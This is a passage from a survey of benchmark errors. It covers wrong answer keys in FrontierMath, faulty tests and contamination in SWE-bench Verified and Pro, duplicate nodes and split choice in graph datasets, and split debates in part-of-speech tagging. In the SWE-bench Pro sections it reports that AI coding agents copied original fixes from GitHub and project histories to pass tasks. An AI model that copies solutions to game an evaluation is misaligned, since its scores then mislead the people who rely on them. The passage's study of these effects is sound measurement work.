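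Comparing scores across versions of FrontierMath can overstate progress. When version 2 appeared, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%, 40 points above the record on version 1. Google's system scored 76% on version 2, so the real improvement was about 12 points.

The correction formula from the first section, $\Delta = e(c-m)$, shows why the order can survive while the level is so wrong. FrontierMath's answers are so hard to guess that $m$, a model's rate of matching wrong keys, is close to zero. If the faulty problems, a share $e$ of the test, are about as hard as the rest, a model that would solve a share $a$ of a sound test scores

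$$\text{observed score} = (1-e)\,a.$$

Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the number of points lost, $ea$, grows with ability. On version 1 of Tier 4, $1-e$ was about 29/48, or 0.6, so a model able to solve 5% of the problems would have scored 3%, losing two points, while one able to solve 90% would have scored 54%, losing 36. At launch, when every model scored below 2%, even this many errors would have barely changed the scores.

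Small error rates also become important near the top of the scale, because they account for a growing share of the apparent failures. With 3% wrong keys, which is close to the estimate for MMLU, and models that never match a wrong key, the same formula gives:

| True ability | Observed score | Share of apparent failures caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 4% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
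| 95% | 92.2% | 36% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |

Rankings are also less reliable among the best models, which are often less than a point apart. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can gain that much by matching a few wrong keys. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which most leading models score above 90%, is an example. The Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models compared on it, but second after a revision that dealt with 88 ambiguous, wrongly keyed or badly graded questions. GSM8K had a much smaller share of faulty questions than FrontierMath, but its ranking changed more.

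LLM Reference lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. A model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key by guessing, so a perfect score is good evidence that few wrong keys remain, unless the model had seen the answers.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by having no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. A mistake in translating a question into Lean could still make the task easier or harder than the original.

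## Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Programming benchmarks grade code with automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and check what it does. They can't use a list of correct answers either, because programmers can solve the same problem in many ways. The best-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's programmers have already resolved.

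The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. According to Epoch AI, each task also contains the programmers' own fix and the tests that came with it, but the model gets neither. After the model has edited the code, the benchmark runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the model's edit works. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

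The tests therefore determine whether a fix counts as correct, but they can be so strict that they reject correct fixes or so weak that they accept wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a strict test from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which isn't in the user's report. A model can make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests stop with an error when they can't find `get_annotation`.

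*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a weak test from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue is a request for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test covers only data with gaps in both the x and the y values. An IBM agent (a language model with tools for working through a task in steps) wrote a fix that removes the gaps from the x and y lists separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The fix passed the test, but the function still fails when only one list has a gap.

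A fix can also do damage that the tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed, and these may not cover everything that a model's fix affects.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried once to remove faulty tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers for each, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers looked for overly specific tests, unclear issues and unreliable software set-ups, all of which can make scores too low. OpenAI doesn't list weak tests, which make scores too high, among the faults the review was meant to remove.

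By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether limitations in the models explained the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required particular details of the original fix, as in the Pylint example. In 26, they checked for something the task didn't mention. One of these came from SymPy, a library for algebra, where a programmer had fixed three issues at once. The task describes one issue, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

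The 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed. Strict tests make models fail, so these problems were bound to include many with strict tests, much as the ImageNet images that every classifier got wrong included many with wrong labels. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find weak tests, because models tend to pass them.

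Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark with a top score of 80.9%. If no model could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train language models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, adapting the questions over 15 turns. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

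GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, and its staff reviewed the published examples.

Contamination can help a model pass a test that is too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. On such tasks, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that programs equally well but wasn't trained on it.

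This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) urges caution about earlier evidence of this kind. One study found that models were better at naming the file that needed editing on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks. Memorization could explain this, but so could the benchmark's unusually clear issues. The audit found that contamination was possible in many places and confirmed it in fewer.

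On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Many need changes to several files, and each comes with human-written requirements. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, it had found less contamination in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had recited a complete fix.

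On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so some of those may be broken too.

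There were four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, tests that were too weak, descriptions that left out a requirement, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

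Other researchers can't check most of OpenAI's verdicts. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't release its labels for individual tasks, and calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. *One to More, More to One* (2026) presents a cleaner subset of SWE-bench Pro that leaves out only tasks with published evidence of a fault. Another public audit supplied evidence against 112 tasks, and OpenAI's audit against one.

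The benchmark's makers have since published a revision that supports OpenAI's estimate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's figure, but 247 of them mainly had faults in the grading software or its set-up. Another 190, or 26% of the benchmark, mainly had unstated requirements, contradictions or weak tests, roughly the faults that OpenAI counted. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

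### How models could score 80.3%

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed many of the broken ones. The table shows the minimum number of broken tasks it passed, assuming that it passed every sound task. The numbers of weak tests come from OpenAI's percentages.

| | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's engineers |
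|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks that the best model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that weak tests can't explain | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes. On the other broken tasks, a model could have guessed what the tests required or reproduced the original fix from its training data.

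The model could also have looked up the fix. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, only 237 of those solutions still passed. The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark, far more than the 26 or 36 passes left to explain. Dan and colleagues don't name the model, so it may not be the one that scored 80.3%. But copying was a known problem. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

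The faults in SWE-bench Pro's tests both raised and lowered scores. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited the tests and reported 8% false positives (wrong fixes that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct fixes that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed, so the two percentages appear to be shares of all attempts. If so, the true success rate in Datacurve's sample was 17 percentage points higher than the tests showed.

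*TestJack* (2026) looked only for wrong fixes that had passed the tests. It rejected 29.2% of the passing solutions on SWE-bench Pro, which lowered the success rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. It rejected even more on DeepSWE (43.5%), although DeepSWE's tests had been written from scratch.

After the tasks were repaired and internet access was blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks remaining in SWE-bench Pro, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. One repaired task concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the description didn't tell the model to drop the ending from "Sample.app". No system solved this task in the earlier runs. After the engineers added the missing instruction, all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked solved it.

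The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of the repairs alone, because the newer test also used newer models. These models may also have memorized the original fixes during training, which blocking internet access can't prevent.

### OpenAI's motives

Some critics suspected that OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Pro because its model had fallen behind a competitor's. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports technology bloggers' complaints about the timing. OpenAI had long cited the benchmark as evidence of its models' coding ability, and dropped it just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, overtook GPT-5.5.

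However, GPT-5.5 had never led on SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI launched the model in April, it scored 58.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, according to BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches*. OpenAI published its score anyway, with a note that AI labs had seen evidence of memorisation on the benchmark.

OpenAI stood to gain from a change of benchmark. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points. It overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, though Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 came first with 77. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on Artificial Analysis's other tests.

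Evidence of the faults also comes from sources other than OpenAI. Datacurve published its findings about six weeks before OpenAI did, and the benchmark's makers later repaired or removed two thirds of the tasks. Datacurve was promoting a competing product, but the makers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in their own benchmark. This evidence doesn't explain why OpenAI published its audit when it did.

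### When faulty tests change the ranking

A simple formula shows how faulty tests affect the order of agents. Let $a$ be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct fix, $r$ the share of those correct fixes that the tests reject, and $w$ the share of its wrong fixes that they accept. The agent's score is then

$$\text{score} = a(1-r) + (1-a)w = w + a(1-r-w).$$

If $r$ and $w$ are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks. With $r = 0.25$ and $w = 0.2$, a true lead of 10 points becomes 5.5.

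The ranking can change when the tests' error rates differ between agents. Suppose an agent writes correct fixes for 65% of the tasks and has these values of $r$ and $w$, so it scores 56%. A second agent writes correct fixes for only 60%, but it remembers many of the original fixes and reuses their function names, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct work. It scores 62% and ranks higher.

UTBoost was the first large re-scoring of the SWE-bench leaderboards, and it dealt with weak tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran them on both the original programmers' fix and the agents' fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak. The software that reads the test results had also misread test names in more than half of the problems, so the team repaired it.

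They re-scored 45 entries from the December 2024 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified and 44 from the one for SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 problems. They found 169 wrong fixes that had passed on Verified and 176 on Lite. Correcting the scores changed the rank of 11 entries on Verified and 18 on Lite. Amazon Q Developer Agent, which had led Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with devlo, which had been second and fell from 54.2%.

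These changes were small. The average entry lost about 0.8 points on Verified and 1.3 on Lite. No entry on Lite moved more than three places, and most of those that moved swapped places with an entry whose score was less than a point away.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Yu also led, found many more wrong fixes. It used GPT-5 to write tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that could pass the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. One new test exposed 25 wrong fixes to the same Django task. The code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text.

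On the 30 leading entries at the end of 2025, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing fixes, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. These are the original top five, with their ranks among the 30 in brackets:

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% (1) | 77.8% (1) | 62.2% (5) |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% (2) | 76.8% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
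| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 75.6% (5) | 61.2% (8) |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% (4) | 76.2% (3) | 63.8% (3) |
| ACoder | 76.4% (5) | 75.8% (4) | 61.8% (6) |

SWE-ABS's tests changed the rank of all 30 entries, but the order remained similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new orders. The number of rank changes exaggerates the effect. UTBoost's tests changed 24 of the same 30 ranks, even though they lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average and the rank correlation was 0.98. The original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, and leads that small on 500 problems are mostly statistical ties, as *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found for the leading entries on Verified.

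A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems were too strict because they required details of the original fix, and the researchers rewrote those tests. Leaving out the 53 problems reduces the average fall to 11.2 points and raises the rank correlation to 0.86. The share of passing fixes that are wrong also remains uncertain. UTBoost's tests rejected about 1% of the same 11,041 fixes, while *TestJack*'s audit of a different set of attempts on Verified rejected 7.6%.

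Both re-scorings rechecked only fixes that had already passed, so they could only lower an agent's score, not restore points it had lost to strict tests. Dan and colleagues repaired both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro but ranked their 11 systems only on the revised tasks, so their results don't show how much the repairs changed the ranking.

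## Different splits and duplicate records in the same data

Scores can change even when the labels don't, because they also depend on which records are used for training and which for testing. Some of the clearest evidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network. In three popular datasets, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations and the labels are research topics. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic by combining the paper's words with information from the papers linked to it.

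For years, researchers tested new models on the same 2016 split of these datasets. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) objected in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* that this favours whichever model overfits that split most.

### Four graph networks on 100 random splits

Shchur and colleagues compared four architectures. GCN is early and fairly simple, MoNet generalises it, GAT learns a weight for each neighbour, and GraphSAGE comes in three variants. They trained them all by the same procedure on eight datasets. For each dataset they drew 100 random splits, with 20 labelled nodes per class for training, and trained every model from 20 random starting points on each split.

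They also compared the standard split with a single random one of the same size:

| Model | Cora, standard | Cora, random | CiteSeer, standard | CiteSeer, random | PubMed, standard | PubMed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
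| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 67.0% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

The best-performing model changes with the split on all three datasets. GAT leads on Cora and CiteSeer with the standard split, while GCN leads on both with the random split. On PubMed, GCN leads with the standard split, but its score drops 9.5 points with the random split and MoNet leads.

This random split was an extreme case for PubMed. GCN's 69.5% is almost three standard deviations below its average over the 100 splits, which was 77.8% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Shchur and colleagues call the new ranking completely different, but GraphSAGE stays last on Cora and CiteSeer, and the other three models, GCN, GAT and MoNet, were close to begin with. Their averages over 100 splits are within 0.9 points of one another on each of the three datasets. A network that ignores the citations averaged 58.2% on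 Cora, 23 points below GCN, and a different split is very unlikely to reverse that gap.

The split matters so much here because the training sets are tiny. PubMed has three classes, so the models learned from only 60 labelled papers. On each of the two PubMed splits in the table, GCN's scores from different starting points had a standard deviation of 1 point or less.

Starting points can matter more for other models. On Amazon Photo, a network of products, GAT's median score was close to those of competing models, but 138 of its 2,000 runs scored below 40%. Those runs lowered its average to 85.7%, compared with 91.2% for GCN.

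da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, found no reliable overall winner among GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer. Over ten varied tasks, the models' average ranks ran only from 2.1 to 2.9. Ten tasks are too few to show that the models are equally good, and on individual datasets some differences were clear. GCN beat GAT by 1.8 points on Cora and 4.3 on CiteSeer, whereas Shchur and colleagues had GAT ahead on the standard splits of both. da Costa and Modenesi used standard splits too, so differences in training or implementation probably reversed the order.

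Small differences can still be consistent across splits. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), near-zero differences between methods on two datasets changed sign from split to split. On a third dataset, a graph transformer led by only 0.28 to 0.67 points, but it led on all ten splits.

### Duplicate pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

A split can also leak answers if the dataset contains the same record more than once. This happened in Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of linked Wikipedia articles in which models predict which of five traffic classes each page belongs to. Researchers used both datasets to test models for heterophilous networks, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Many believed standard graph networks did badly on such data and designed specialised models for it.

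Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, found groups of pages in Squirrel and Chameleon with exactly the same links and monthly traffic. One group in Chameleon has 92 pages, all with an average of 14,480 views and the same 18 neighbours. Duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Their text features can differ, so a search for identical text could have missed them.

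A random split puts some members of a group in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then find the answer for a test page by matching its links to those of a training page, without learning anything general about traffic. Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates and retrained 17 models. These are eight of them, with ranks among the 17 in brackets:

| Model | Type | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
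|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | Specialised | 68.9% (1) | 35.9% (10) | 77.9% (1) | 40.6% (4) |
| GloGNN | Specialised | 61.2% (3) | 35.1% (14) | 70.0% (3) | 25.9% (17) |
| FAGCN | Specialised | 47.6% (4) | 41.1% (1) | 64.2% (5) | 41.9% (1) |
| JacobiConv | Specialised | 46.2% (5) | 29.7% (17) | 68.3% (4) | 39.0% (10) |
| GPR-GNN | Specialised | 33.4% (13) | 39.0% (3) | 47.3% (14) | 39.9% (6) |
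| GCN | Standard | 39.1% (6) | 39.5% (2) | 50.2% (10) | 40.9% (3) |
| GraphSAGE | Standard | 35.8% (9) | 36.1% (9) | 50.2% (9) | 37.8% (13) |
| GAT | Standard | 32.2% (14) | 35.6% (11) | 45.0% (16) | 39.2% (9) |

On Squirrel, FSGNN went from 30 points ahead of GCN to almost 4 points behind it after filtering. The rank correlation between the original and filtered rankings, calculated from the published ranks of all 17 models, is only about 0.2 on each dataset, which is lower than for any of the ImageNet corrections.

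Filtering also removed more than half of the data, which could lower scores by itself, but GCN's score on Squirrel hardly changed and several other models improved. The best evidence of leakage comes from an ordinary network that processes each page separately. Adding each page's list of links to the network's input raised its accuracy from 33.9% to 65.5% on the original Squirrel, but only from 36.6% to 38.4% on the filtered version.

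The filtered datasets are too small to establish a new ranking of the models. On filtered Chameleon, 14 of the 17 models score between 36.7% and 41.9%, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.7 points. The rank correlations are therefore low partly because the new scores are noisy, although noise can't explain a score drop of more than 30 points.

For a better comparison, Platonov and colleagues built five larger datasets, each with 10,000 to 49,000 nodes. Standard models took 13 of the 15 top-three places, and FSGNN took the other two. The paper concludes that recent progress on heterophilous data was largely illusory. That goes a little too far, because the "standard" models included versions of GAT and a graph transformer that used a modification from the specialised literature. The modification keeps a node's own information separate from its neighbours', and it improved both models on most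 of the new datasets.

### When duplicates change the order

CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures from earlier sections, has duplicates too, but they do much less damage. If a share $d$ of the test items are duplicates of training items, and a model's accuracy is $a_d$ on those and $a_c$ on the rest, the duplicates raise its score by

$$\text{score} - a_c = d\,(a_d - a_c).$$

Recht and colleagues found that about 8% of CIFAR-10's test images have near-duplicates in the training set, and most models classified 99% to 100% of these correctly. A model that scores 93% overall would get about 92.4% on the other images, so the duplicates raise its score by only 0.6 points. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports a lower share of duplicates in CIFAR-10's test set, 3.3%, but 10% in CIFAR-100's. Duplicates add more on CIFAR-100 because scores there are lower. A model that classifies all of the duplicates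 and 80% of the other images correctly would gain 2 points from the duplicates.

In Squirrel and Chameleon, both the share of duplicates and the accuracy gap are much larger. Platonov and colleagues report that GraphSAGE correctly classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% of its other pages. Duplicates make up 61% of the data, so the formula gives a gain of about 17 points. These figures imply an overall score near 64%, well above the 50.2% in the table, so they probably come from a differently trained version of the model.

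Duplicates don't change the ranking of models if every model gets all of them right. Each model's score is then $d + (1-d)\,a_c$, where $d$ is the fraction of test records that are duplicates and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on the rest, so the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. CIFAR-10 is close to this case. On Squirrel, some models exploited the duplicates far better than others, so the ranking mostly reflected that ability.

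A similar problem affects networks that change over time. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), many links in such networks recur, so a baseline that only memorises past links can do surprisingly well at predicting future ones, which can change how methods rank.

### Graph benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The older heterophilous datasets have stayed popular. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of datasets, 42.4% used the group that includes Squirrel, which made that group the second most popular of the five.

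The same group includes Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, networks of university web pages with 183 to 251 nodes each. One class in Texas has a single member. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, every graph method scores lower than the best published result from a neural network that ignores links. This comparison favours the neural network because Ritzert took its best result from the whole literature, including later papers. On such a small dataset, the best of many results is likely to be partly luck.

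Ritzert also found that 67.1% of the papers give at least one method a significantly lower score than an earlier paper had reported for it, which makes a new model look better than it is. Some of these gaps may come from incompatible experiments or from chance, since Ritzert matched methods by name and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The same name can refer to different datasets or models. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) acknowledges the duplicates in Squirrel and Chameleon but uses the original versions for its main results, because they are standard, and puts the filtered versions in an appendix. Its GCN scores 34.8% on filtered Squirrel, while Platonov and colleagues' GCN, which had extra layers and shortcut connections, scored 39.5% with the same ten splits.

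Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that graph learning will lose relevance without better benchmarks. They criticise inconsistent splits, weak baselines and datasets as small as MUTAG, which has 188 graphs, and suggest competitions with hidden test sets. Newer collections address some of these problems. *GraphBench* (2025) has fixed evaluation rules and splits suited to each field. *GraphLand* (2024) has industrial data with splits by date. On all but one dataset, these splits were harder than random ones for every model tested.

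Even a carefully specified split can change after publication. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) leaves out Squirrel and Chameleon because of the leakage and uses circuit data from GraphBench instead. But the splits in GraphBench's repository differed in size from those in the original GraphBench paper, so the published scores were no longer comparable with results on the new splits.

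### Standard splits against random splits

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argued for using many random splits, because a single split can mislead. They tested part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers had long compared these taggers on a fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text.

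Gorman and Bedrick worried that researchers fit their systems to the quirks of a familiar split, often without realising it. Journals and conferences make this worse if they mostly publish systems that beat the record on that split. To test this, Gorman and Bedrick selected nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result of its time, and got six to run. On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant. They then retrained all six on 20 random splits and repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, which contains many of the same sentences with new annotations by a single expert.

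| Older and newer tagger | Newer tagger's lead on the standard split | Significantly better on random splits, Penn Treebank | Significantly better on random splits, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 points | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 points | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 points | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
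| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the taggers' ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not. Chance is probably not the only reason, because it should make the smallest leads the least reliable, and the Stanford tagger's lead was larger than two others that held up on nearly every random split of the Penn Treebank. This supports Gorman and Bedrick's view that the Stanford tagger was overfit to the standard split. It may still be slightly better than LAPOS on the Penn Treebank, where it scored lower in only two of the 20 splits, but on OntoNotes it scored lower in 14.

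Gorman and Bedrick also noticed that scores were slightly higher on random splits. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. A random split of sentences would scatter that article across both sets, so a tagger could learn the word from some of the article's sentences and be tested on others. This makes the test easier, much as duplicates do.

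Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are misleading too, because they measure how well a system handles more text from the same dataset, while users apply it to new text. They compared several kinds of split on seven language tasks. One put the longest sentences in the test set. Another, called adversarial, made the test set as different from the training set as they could. They also tested the models on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year.

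The scores below are the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model eliminated:

| Task | Random split | Long sentences in test set | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's encoding | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
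| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | -0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Models scored higher on random splits than on new samples in all seven tasks, including estimating the quality of translations. Even the adversarial splits overestimated performance on new samples in four of the seven. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent test sets, or several deliberately biased splits if new data are unavailable.

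Most of this evidence concerns scores, and the paper gives only one example of a change in ranking. Removing the tagger's last layer, which chooses all the tags in a sentence jointly, lowered its score on random splits (from 0.962 to 0.952) but raised it on the new sample (from 0.927 to 0.930). That sample came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and Søgaard and colleagues accept that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results.

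The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Random splits can show whether one system's lead depends on a particular division of a corpus, but not whether the lead would hold on text from another source or a later date. A single new test set can't show how much of a lead is due to chance.

Later work in other fields suggests that the effect on rankings depends on what a random split leaks between the training and test sets. Chemistry datasets contain many similar molecules. *Splytters* (2026) explains that chemists often keep molecules with the same core structure on one side of the split, or train on older compounds and test on newer ones. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), splitting HIV data by core structure lowered the scores of every method for picking promising compounds but barely changed their ranking (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.96).

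*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports the opposite result for sensor data. It compares 112 combinations of training settings, whose median precision was 99% on a random split, 80% on devices absent from training and 53% on people absent from training. The random-split ranking had a correlation of only about 0.3 with each of the other two rankings, which had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Among the 83 combinations that did best on the random split, the relationship was negative, so choosing the one with the highest random-split score would have been worse than choosing one at random.

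*Time to Split* (2025) reports that the rankings of product recommendation systems regularly changed with the method of splitting the data, but stayed stable on two of the datasets.

### The split compared with other sources of chance

In the variance study from the first section, Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing the starting values generally caused less than half as much variance in scores as redrawing the data. Their five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks using the model BERT, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune-system molecules.

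They also varied the order of the training examples, the random alterations of training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. To vary the data, they drew training examples at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They drew the test set from the examples left out.

The order of the training examples caused about as much variance as the starting values. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so a source with half as much variance as redrawing the data has 71% as much standard deviation. Starting values are therefore a smaller but not negligible source of uncertainty.

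Bouthillier and colleagues separately studied the tuning of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They ran each of three common search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the variance in final scores across repeats was about as large as the variance from starting values.

The effect of redrawing the data came mostly from the limited size of the test sets. If a model has a probability $\tau$ of getting an item wrong and the test set has $n$ items, sampling error has a standard deviation of

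$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a measured error rate is 0.3 points with 10,000 test items and an error rate of 10%, and 2.9 points with 250 items and an error rate of 30%. RTE, one of the two language tasks, has about 2,500 examples, so its test sets contain about 250. In the graph experiments, by contrast, Shchur and colleagues tested on nearly all of PubMed's nodes, so the large variation there must come mainly from the choice of the few training nodes.

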